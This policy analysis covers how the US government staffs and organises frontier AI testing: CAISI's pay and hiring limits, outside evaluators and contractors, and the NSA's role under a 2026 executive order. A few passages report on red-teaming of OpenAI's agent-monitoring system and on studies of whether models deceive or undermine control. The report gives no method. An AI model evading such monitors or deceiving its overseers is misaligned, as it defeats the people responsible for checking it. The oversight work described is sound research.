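Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in industry. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to other work. Short stays make the lower pay easier to accept but require constant recruitment. If 33 people each stayed for two years, CAISI would have to replace about 16 of them every year. If each newcomer took three months to become useful, the staff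 would spend an eighth of their time learning the job.

The $195,200 salary that IFP uses is also the most the ordinary pay system allows. To pay senior researchers more, NIST has to use special categories for scientific and senior posts or hire outside the normal competitive process. IFP considers this necessary for team leaders.

Hiring rules, as well as pay, limit who CAISI can recruit. It employs only US citizens and expects them to work in person, in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship rule excludes foreign researchers who already work at American AI companies, some of whom may know the models best. Staff who handle classified tests also need a security clearance, which can add months to hiring. These rules make sense for a body that works with the intelligence agencies.

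NIST's careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, described each of CAISI's six teams as "not hiring at this time". NIST gives no reason, but not hiring would be natural for a centre whose loan had just run out.

The loss of two directors in 2026 probably made the work harder. The White House had Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, removed in April after four days in the job. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that he was removed after officials realised where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

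Burns's removal matters for recruitment because many people learn how frontier models work at the leading companies. A candidate from Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to give up a well-paid job for a government post that could end within a week. But a background in industry did not automatically disqualify people. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July.

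CAISI may also lose senior staff to other parts of government. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. They would be almost a tenth of its staff of about 33, and probably among the hardest to replace.

UK AISI has recruited from within government as well as outside it. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The influence such posts offer may attract people whom a civil-service salary alone would not. CAISI has had less influence to offer, since the White House made its decisions about Mythos and GPT-5.6 with little input from it.

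### Are the right experts too scarce to buy?

A larger budget would be of limited use if there were hardly anyone suitable to hire. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this is true of the people who write the hardest test questions. As models improve, they answer the easy questions correctly and only the hard ones still distinguish between them. In the paper's model, the usefulness of question $j$ is

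$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)(1 - z_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best models, and $z_j$ is the extent to which developers or their models have already seen the question or prepared for it. The function $\phi$ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal, so a question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. Evaluators therefore need harder questions each time the best models improve.

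Esposito and Zhang think only about 1% of professionals can write test questions that are hard enough for the best models. These people need deep knowledge of a subject, judgement that nobody can reduce to rules, familiarity with how AI models fail, and skill in designing tests. Ten thousand ordinary experts would not replace a hundred of these people, because they would mostly write questions the best models can already answer. Training takes years, and Esposito and Zhang say that financial incentives alone cannot speed it up.

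The data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models, and cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15–25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs, and those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35–50% more. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for people working on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

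These figures show that clients pay more for difficult work, but not that higher pay fails to attract experts, because the study does not measure how many more come forward when pay rises. The model cannot show this either, because it assumes that harder questions become increasingly expensive to produce. If anything, the data suggest that higher pay does attract experts, since the company found people for its hardest tasks by paying them up to 50% more. The company also profits from placing such experts, and the sample includes no specialists in biological weapons or hacking.

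A well-funded centre could afford a premium of that size. Paying 20 specialists 50% more than IFP's standard salary would cost about $2 million more a year, or $4.6 million if overheads rose in proportion. That is at most about 5% of the equipped centre's budget, but could be almost half of CAISI's current $10 million. Some specialists would want far more than this to leave a leading AI company. Others might work a few hours a week and keep their main jobs, as professionals on such platforms can.

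The argument also applies better to ranking models than to judging whether they are dangerous, because a ranking needs questions that stay hard enough for the best model. A danger threshold depends on what an attacker has to do, which does not get harder with each new model. Mythos Preview saturated UK AISI's longest cyber tasks, and that result showed it could do the work. Officials still need hard tasks to measure later models, but they do not need an endless supply to know that a model has passed a danger threshold.

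A team can also combine skills that one person rarely has together. Suppose a country has 1,000 suitable virologists, of whom 5% understand how AI models fail, and 10% of those can design a test. Only five people have all three skills. If the centre pairs virologists with its own machine-learning and measurement staff, it can choose from all 1,000, although the pairs will work more slowly than one person with all three skills and may miss some subtle failures.

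A shortage of experts matters most when time is short. If a developer offers a month of access to a new model, a government cannot train a new virologist in that month, whatever salary it offers, and an expert with the right clearance may already be working for another agency. But Britain's larger staff suggests that money and stable support can attract enough people for a serious testing programme. The United States has a much larger AI industry to recruit from, so CAISI's budget and hiring freeze explain its small size better than a shortage of experts does.

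## Can a government borrow or buy the expertise it lacks?

A testing body of about 33 people, such as CAISI, cannot employ a specialist in every subject it tests. It can borrow staff from other agencies, hire a research centre or a company, rely on nonprofit evaluators or private auditors, or bring in individual experts for a few weeks.

| Source | What it supplies | Who pays | Conflict of interest | What the government must do itself |
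|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agencies and national laboratories | Secret knowledge, cleared staff, secure computers | Taxpayers, often through the other agency's budget | The lending agency's own work comes first | Choose the models and the deadlines |
| Federally funded research centres | Technical staff who take no money from developers | The agency that sponsors the centre | Dependence on the sponsor | Make the final decision |
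| Contractors | Large sets of test questions and test runs | The government, or both sides in a joint project | The contractor may also work for AI developers | Control the secret questions, interpret the results |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Experience with unreleased models | Donors, with free model use from developers | Dependence on developers' goodwill | Test what the evaluators could not see |
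| Licensed auditors | Regular audits of developers | Probably the developers | Reluctance to lose a client | Set standards, check the auditors |
| Individual experts | Up-to-date knowledge from industry and universities | The government or the expert's employer | Shares in AI companies, a job to return to | Supervise, and keep people away from their employer's models |

### Other agencies and national laboratories

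In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. It connects the institute's testers with experts from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, so CAISI can get help with classified subjects without employing the specialists itself.

The Energy Department's laboratories have the most to offer on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work, says Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and deep expertise in these fields. The national laboratories were also the first to host frontier models in classified settings, where testers could ask secret questions without showing them to a developer.

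The Institute for Law and AI interviewed current and former officials for *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), a study of how the United States could call up AI experts in a crisis. One said that the laboratories have more expertise than people generally realise. But the officials stressed that very few people are experts in both AI and another relevant field, such as biology. Specialists from different fields need time to learn each other's technical language, often more than a crisis allows. A 30-day test before a model's release has the same problem, so it would help if CAISI's staff and the laboratories' chemists had already worked together.

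Borrowing staff leaves the lending agency with fewer people. LawAI describes the government's AI teams as mostly small and overstretched, and Horizon reports that CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year. The laboratories may also have a mild conflict of interest, since they use OpenAI's models through a partnership and could be testing their own supplier.

### Federally funded research centres

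The US government also pays for research centres run by universities and nonprofits. An agency sponsors each centre, usually for many years, and the centre can pay staff more than the civil service does.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of these centres as assessors, to provide an outside check on the NSA. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write a secret test of models' cyber abilities and also decides which models meet the test's threshold. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money and have no stake in whether a model meets the threshold. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

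These centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the department would be paying for a check on one of its own agencies. Publishing at least a summary of each assessment would help, because outsiders could then see when the NSA had overruled the centre.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says the Software Engineering Institute's AI work concentrates on defence and does not provide the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models that NIST needs. This gap matters less for a cyber test than for a biology test, but the institute would probably still have to hire or retrain people.

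The same proposal recommends a new centre for the Commerce Department. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A full version could resemble the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, so a new one would not be ready in time for the next few models.

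### Contractors and the DualChem benchmark

A contractor can help a government build benchmarks. CAISI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, announced a joint research agreement in February 2025 and published their first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later. It covers chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to make a particular kind of molecule.

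According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject. Experts compiled 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that score is about four percentage points.

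The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

This is useful evidence about safeguards but weaker evidence about uplift. A model can answer 67% of the questions correctly without making a novice much more successful in a laboratory, so CAISI would need a trial like the virus-building one to measure uplift. Somebody in government has to know this so that officials don't read the 67% score as a measure of danger.

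Scale kept the questions secret, which protects the test from developers, but Scale itself knows the answers. It also works for private companies, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025. CAISI should therefore keep some questions that Scale has never seen.

Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that outside testing saves governments from building costly facilities that would probably not keep up with demand. Scale has an obvious interest in this argument, though CAISI's small budget makes it plausible. Under the plan Scale announced, developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. A developer could share only its good results, so officials should insist on seeing every result.

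### Nonprofit evaluators

Nonprofit evaluators have experience that few government testers can match. METR, for example, has tested or reviewed models from several leading developers. METR says it already works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office.

Donors pay for METR's work. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, almost five times CAISI's budget for the fiscal year, though donors may pay it over several years. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free model access and tokens from developers. A developer could therefore make METR's work harder by withdrawing that help.

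METR has still criticised developers publicly. METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In the original version of its review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

A small team can also find serious problems if it gets enough access. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses.

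A government that relies on nonprofits also has to consider their security. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and the key gave access only to public models. The danger would be greater if a government had shared secret tests with METR.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them much the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

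Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

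Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank cannot choose someone else, whereas Anthropic selected METR and wrote the terms with it.

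OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November, with four outside organisations:

- Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it may publicly explain the limits of its access.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
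- METR will assess the behaviour and monitoring of models, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Goodfire will examine models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and chooses which employees Apollo's team may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but others share its main criticism. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice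 of evaluators but also concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge.

OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. This gives the US government a reason to ask for the results. But the companies negotiated the terms with the evaluators, so a government cannot count on seeing more than the public version.

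### Licensed private auditors

A government could instead require every large developer to hire an auditor. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license and supervise private organisations that audit models. Each frontier company would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. The draft also contained a clause to override state laws, which might have affected Illinois's audit law.

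Licensing would give CAISI influence over far more tests than its own staff could run. But companies would probably pay their auditors, as they do for financial audits, and an auditor that fears losing a client may go easy on it. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI developers, refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If a public body then assigned the auditors, companies could not choose a lenient one.

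CAISI would also need people who can recognise a bad audit. Otherwise a licence would show only that an auditor had completed the paperwork.

### Calling up experts at short notice

Some of the best candidates would never take a permanent government job but might help for a month. LawAI divides the experts a government might need in a crisis into eight groups:

- researchers who develop ways to understand and control models
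- evaluators and red teamers
- specialists in how several AI agents interact
- engineers who can monitor computing hardware or shut a system down
- defenders against model theft, backdoors and similar attacks
- security staff who prevent jailbreaks and other misuse of AI products
- data specialists who can trace tampering or leaked information
- specialists in safety and risk management who check controls against official standards

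Most of these people work outside government. AI companies and other technology firms employ the largest share and cover nearly all eight groups. Universities are strong in theoretical work, and nonprofits often study subjects that companies neglect. Federally funded research centres have fewer people than industry, but more of them have security clearances. LawAI calls its map a best guess, because companies rarely disclose their expertise and nobody keeps a full list.

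The study identifies three promising ways to hire these people temporarily. Even these routinely take three to six months.

| Hiring route | Who is eligible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and research centres | Excludes AI companies |
| Appointment as an expert or consultant | People from any employer, and independent researchers | They may not do the work of regular staff |
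| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring | Varies, but often broad | The government pays the full salary |

Security clearances add more delay, sometimes more than a year for access to the most sensitive intelligence. They also exclude foreign citizens, as CAISI's own hiring rules do, and some agencies reject people for past drug use. Many company employees own shares or options in their employer and are unlikely to sell them for a few weeks of public service.

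LawAI recommends a national reserve of experts who get their clearances in advance, train together and keep their normal jobs until the government calls them. In June 2026 the White House ordered the federal personnel office to create a similar reserve, called the "AI National Security Strategic Reserve". Horizon announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in federal offices faster than usual.

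A reserve of outside experts would add more to the range of skills available than to the amount of staff time. If 100 experts each served 20 days a year, they would provide about as many working days as nine full-time employees. But they might include the one toxicologist or chip engineer that a particular test requires. The government would have to avoid asking reservists to judge their own employer's model or a direct competitor's.

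### How much skill does a buyer need?

Governments have good reason to outsource most of the work. Experts who stay in industry or research keep up with new models, and a government needs many of them only occasionally. Outsiders can also publish assessments when officials cannot. METR continued to publish its own after the administration stopped CAISI from doing so.

The arguments for in-house work are secrecy, continuity and control. A government can share its secret tests with its own cleared staff and decide what they examine next. A nonprofit may prefer a different research question, and a contractor may drop government work for a better-paying client. In-house staff also remember which methods failed on the last model.

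A ministry with no technical staff might hire a company to assess whether a new model would help novices make a nerve agent. The company might report that the risk is low because the model scored 40% on a chemistry test. The ministry could not tell whether 40% is low, whether the company counted refusals as failures, or whether better prompts would have doubled the score. It would also have struggled to write a good contract, because it would not have known to ask for tests on a version of the model without safeguards.

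The ministry could pay a second company to check. Suppose each company misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they use the same prompts and tools, both could miss it close to 20% of the time. If the companies disagree, the ministry has nobody who can work out which is right.

US rules are already meant to prevent this. According to LawAI, an agency whose contractors do critical work must have "sufficient internal capability" to evaluate that work and come up with alternatives. A department that wants to sponsor a new research centre must also show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the centre. But LawAI warns that the officials who manage contracts for AI expertise may lack the background or time to judge the work.

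A small team could check a contractor's work without repeating the whole test. It could reread a random sample of transcripts, rerun a few tasks with its own prompts and add some secret questions. It could also test the contractor, as it would its own evaluators, on a model with a hidden ability that the team already knows about.

Such checks detect high error rates more reliably than low ones. Suppose the contractor reports several hundred failed attempts, and the team rereads 30 of them. The team has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake if the contractor mislabelled 10% of the reported failures, but only a 26% chance if it mislabelled 1%. These figures hold only if the readers recognise a mistake when they see one, which in chemistry means having a chemist on the team.

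Even experts can struggle to check a complicated case. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. A ministry without technical staff would not have known how much weight to give the researchers' findings.

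A team for one subject, such as chemistry, might need at least four or five people: a machine-learning researcher, an engineer, a statistician and one or two chemists with security clearances. A government could share the first three across subjects and buy most of the question writing, software and routine test runs. It should set the danger threshold, write some secret questions and make the final judgement itself. The team should also run a few complete evaluations each year, because people who only review others' tests will soon fall behind on how the newest models behave.

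## Should a security agency or a civilian science body run the evaluations?

A government that sets its own danger thresholds has to decide which agency will test models against them. Britain put its testers in a science ministry, and the United States put CAISI in the Commerce Department. But in June 2026, President Trump gave the leading role in judging models' cyber abilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models.

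### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It gave three agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

| Step | Who decides | Whom they consult |
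|---|---|---|
| Building the benchmark and setting the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House officials; the Commerce Department, through NIST's director |
| Designating a covered frontier model | The NSA Director | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director, Defense Department officials |
| Giving the government early access | The developer | Nobody required |
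| Choosing other "trusted partners" for early access | The developer and the government together | Nobody required |

NIST therefore helps design the test but does not apply it, and the order never mentions CAISI. The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body like NIST.

A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. This happens before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the government can test it well before the public release. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

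Three days later Trump signed a companion memorandum on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It told the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their technology, for example by running red-team exercises with them and helping them vet staff. It also gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until early October to propose standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security. The Commerce Department has no role in this work.

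The order has the NSA judge whether a model would be dangerous in other people's hands, while the memorandum has it help determine whether a system is reliable enough for American soldiers and spies to use. The memorandum also calls for national security staff to get the best models "without delay", so the NSA both tests these models and is keen to use them.

### How the scheme has worked since August

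The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither criterion clearly. Several officials review each model, under rules that limit access and require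 it to be logged. Officials also asked companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final one, which makes the results more relevant to the released model but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

The framework excludes open-weight models, although the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 showed that governments can test one before release.

It is unclear how much testing has taken place under the framework. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, according to DiMolfetta. In September the White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from British testers until a US review was complete, which suggests that some kind of review was under way by then. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says people expected the framework to mirror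 reviews the government was already doing. One of these reviews covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release on 9 July. The government does not appear to have published a list of the models it has designated.

The order also provided no new funding. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says the order leaves unclear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmark. The NSA probably does most of this work, since the Treasury is new to AI policy and CISA is short of staff.

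### The case for the NSA

To judge whether a new model would help a foreign intelligence service break into an American power station, an evaluator needs to know what that service can already do. The NSA has studied such services for decades and knows which attacks they use, whereas CAISI would have to ask the NSA or guess.

The NSA can also test models against military and foreign networks, which a civilian laboratory could not do alone. DiMolfetta, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has been using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluating how well the model can find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

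Secrecy has advantages in a cyber test. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* explains that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Classification also keeps the test questions out of models' training data.

Staff and buildings matter less to the choice. Horizon describes the NSA as having one of the government's strongest groups of technical cyber specialists, while CAISI has about 33 people to cover all its subjects. But Congress could pay for more civilian specialists, and a civilian body can test in borrowed secure facilities, as CAISI's agreements with developers already allow.

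The last argument for the NSA is its influence. Two of the most powerful officials in the debate, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. Under the order, the NSA Director officially determines whether a model is covered, which is more authority than anyone has given CAISI. However, a president could give a civilian body the same authority with another order.

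### The case for a civilian body

OpenAI is CAISI's most prominent supporter among developers. In early June it published a policy paper calling for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. The Wall Street Journal reported both in a story that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI's support is evidence that developers trust CAISI, but not that CAISI's tests are better, because OpenAI has an obvious interest in who tests its models and may simply prefer testers it knows.

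That trust matters as long as developers give access voluntarily. The Defense Department, the NSA's parent, called Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. To take part in the framework, Anthropic would have to give unreleased models to an agency of the department it is fighting in court. The dispute has not stopped cooperation so far. Anthropic let the NSA use Mythos, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all commented on a draft of the framework. But another dispute could easily interrupt this cooperation.

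Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, is among those who argue for published work. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he argues that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also praises the NSA's cyber expertise and wants it to work with CAISI.

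Publishing a benchmark also lets outsiders find mistakes in it, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Pro. If the NSA's benchmark has similar faults, only people with the right clearance can find them, and most of those people work for the government.

The NSA's expertise is also narrow. The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, while CAISI's mandate includes biological and chemical weapons. Horizon reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, expects a jump in AI's biological abilities soon, comparable to the one Mythos brought in hacking. Others doubt this, but if he is right, a scheme led by the NSA would be poorly placed to measure the jump. Besides CAISI, the Energy Department's laboratories would be an alternative, because they know more about biological and chemical weapons. Kratsios suggested in 2025 that the Energy Department, the Defense Department or the intelligence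 agencies could evaluate such risks.

Finally, the people who test a capability should not be the people who want to use it. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a router that both American hospitals and Chinese ministries use. The hospitals are safer if the manufacturer hears about the flaw at once, but the NSA may want it kept secret so that it can spy on the ministries. The order partly addresses this conflict through a Treasury-led clearinghouse, which includes the NSA and coordinates the repair of software flaws. CAISI does not spy, so it does not have the same reason to keep flaws secret.

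### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The story said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally, and that some officials resented Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Earlier, in May, White House officials had CAISI take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

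Despite the halt, in July CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, the preliminary results for Kimi K3. Both are Chinese open-weight models, which the new framework excludes. Officials may have allowed these reports because the reports could not interfere with the NSA's work, or because officials favoured publishing comparisons with China. By November, ABC News described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

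This is evidence for both sides. The NSA's supporters could say that detailed reports on a dangerous model might help attackers, so it was reasonable to pause them while the government sorted out its rules. But the halt covered a whole type of report, and officials could have removed sensitive passages instead. Giving evaluations to a civilian agency does not guarantee publication either. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. A civilian body can publish more easily than the NSA, but if a president's advisers can order it not to, it needs an explicit right to publish.

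### Mythos, Fable and CAISI's influence

In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, but these effectively took both models off the market (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government let the models return after working with Anthropic to strengthen their security.

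This should have been a good opportunity for CAISI, which is part of the department that made the decision. It had apparently tested the model days earlier, and its head, Chris Fall, had received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Yet the magazine Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. It describes a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, an investor and former Trump AI adviser. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

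There is no public evidence that the NSA's technical advice had more influence than CAISI's. Transformer repeats a list, first published by Politico, of seven officials who took part in the White House's initial discussions, and none of them is from the NSA, though the agency may have advised the White House in other ways. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 for a while because of the dispute. Moving the tests to a more powerful agency would not have helped much if the officials making the decision were not using test results.

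The order could change this by making a test result the first step in deciding which models to review. That would improve on the June decision, whoever ran the test.

### What the system cards show

The system cards (developers' safety reports) for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit several findings to UK AISI and none to CAISI. On its face, this suggests that the British testers did better work.

Confidentiality could explain some of the difference, since a company cannot publish a classified finding. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, so CAISI may have asked the company not to mention its results. But the instruction concerned CAISI's own reports and would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from thanking CAISI for finding a flaw. UK AISI also works with secret material and still gets public credit.

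Size could also explain some of this, since UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If the cards listed four findings in total, and each was three times as likely to come from UK AISI as from CAISI, the chance that none came from CAISI would be $0.75^4$, or about 32%. With eight findings, it would be about 10%. So a complete absence of credits for CAISI is not very surprising, even if its staff are just as good.

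The cards are better evidence of what the public can learn from each body than of how well each body tests models. Congress could find out more by asking the companies, in confidence if necessary, how many flaws each body reported and how serious they were.

### Should the NSA set the standard and apply it?

Some critics object that the NSA helps write the benchmark and set the threshold, and that its director then decides which models meet it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, adds that a developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the designation, which the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

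The criticism is partly right. The Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, so the NSA does not set the standard alone. The order is also ambiguous, because it mentions both the threshold and the designation, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA Director, which could mean either. DiMolfetta and Tech Policy Press both take it to mean deciding which models qualify. In practice, the NSA's greater expertise probably gives it the most influence over both the threshold and the designation.

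Many public bodies both set a standard and apply it. A food agency, for example, may limit lead in drinking water and also test the water. This is usually acceptable because the limit is public, another laboratory can repeat the test, and the water company can appeal. The order gives developers none of these protections, so an error could easily go uncorrected.

Errors are likely when a model is close to the threshold. Suppose the secret test has 40 tasks, the threshold is 20 successes, and a model's true success rate is 45%. If the tasks are independent, the model still has almost a one-in-three chance of reaching the threshold by luck. If the developer could see the method, it would ask for more runs, but the result alone gives it no basis for asking. The test can also miss a dangerous model by chance, and the public would have no way to notice.

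The order itself attaches no penalty to the label. But the export controls on Mythos and Fable showed that the government can restrict a model without new legislation, so developers have reason to worry about how officials will use the label. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such restrictions affect companies' willingness to comply.

The government's reason for secrecy is strong for some parts of the scheme and weak for others. If the test includes an exploit that only the NSA has found, publishing the task would reveal the exploit. Publishing the exact threshold could also help an adversary choose which model to steal. It is much harder to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing how many runs the NSA requires, how a developer can challenge a result, or how often two teams of testers agree.

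Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend, because the order does not classify it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies that did not attend the August briefings may not know what the rules are or whether their next model falls under them. Forlini could not establish whether the administration had security reasons for the secrecy or did not want outside experts to comment.

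Experts with clearances could check the benchmark without making it public. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed giving this job to federally funded research centres, which would provide a second opinion on the NSA's thresholds. CAISI's staff could also do it if the order gave NIST a role in designation.

### Britain's mixed arrangement

UK AISI is a civilian body with close ties to the security services. Its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and its main partner for cyber work is the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. According to Transformer, AISI also has more influence across government than CAISI does, including on regulation.

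The British arrangement differs from the American one. The NSA obtained Anthropic's Mythos model directly from the company. According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts have said they got access through UK AISI, the civilian body that dealt with Anthropic.

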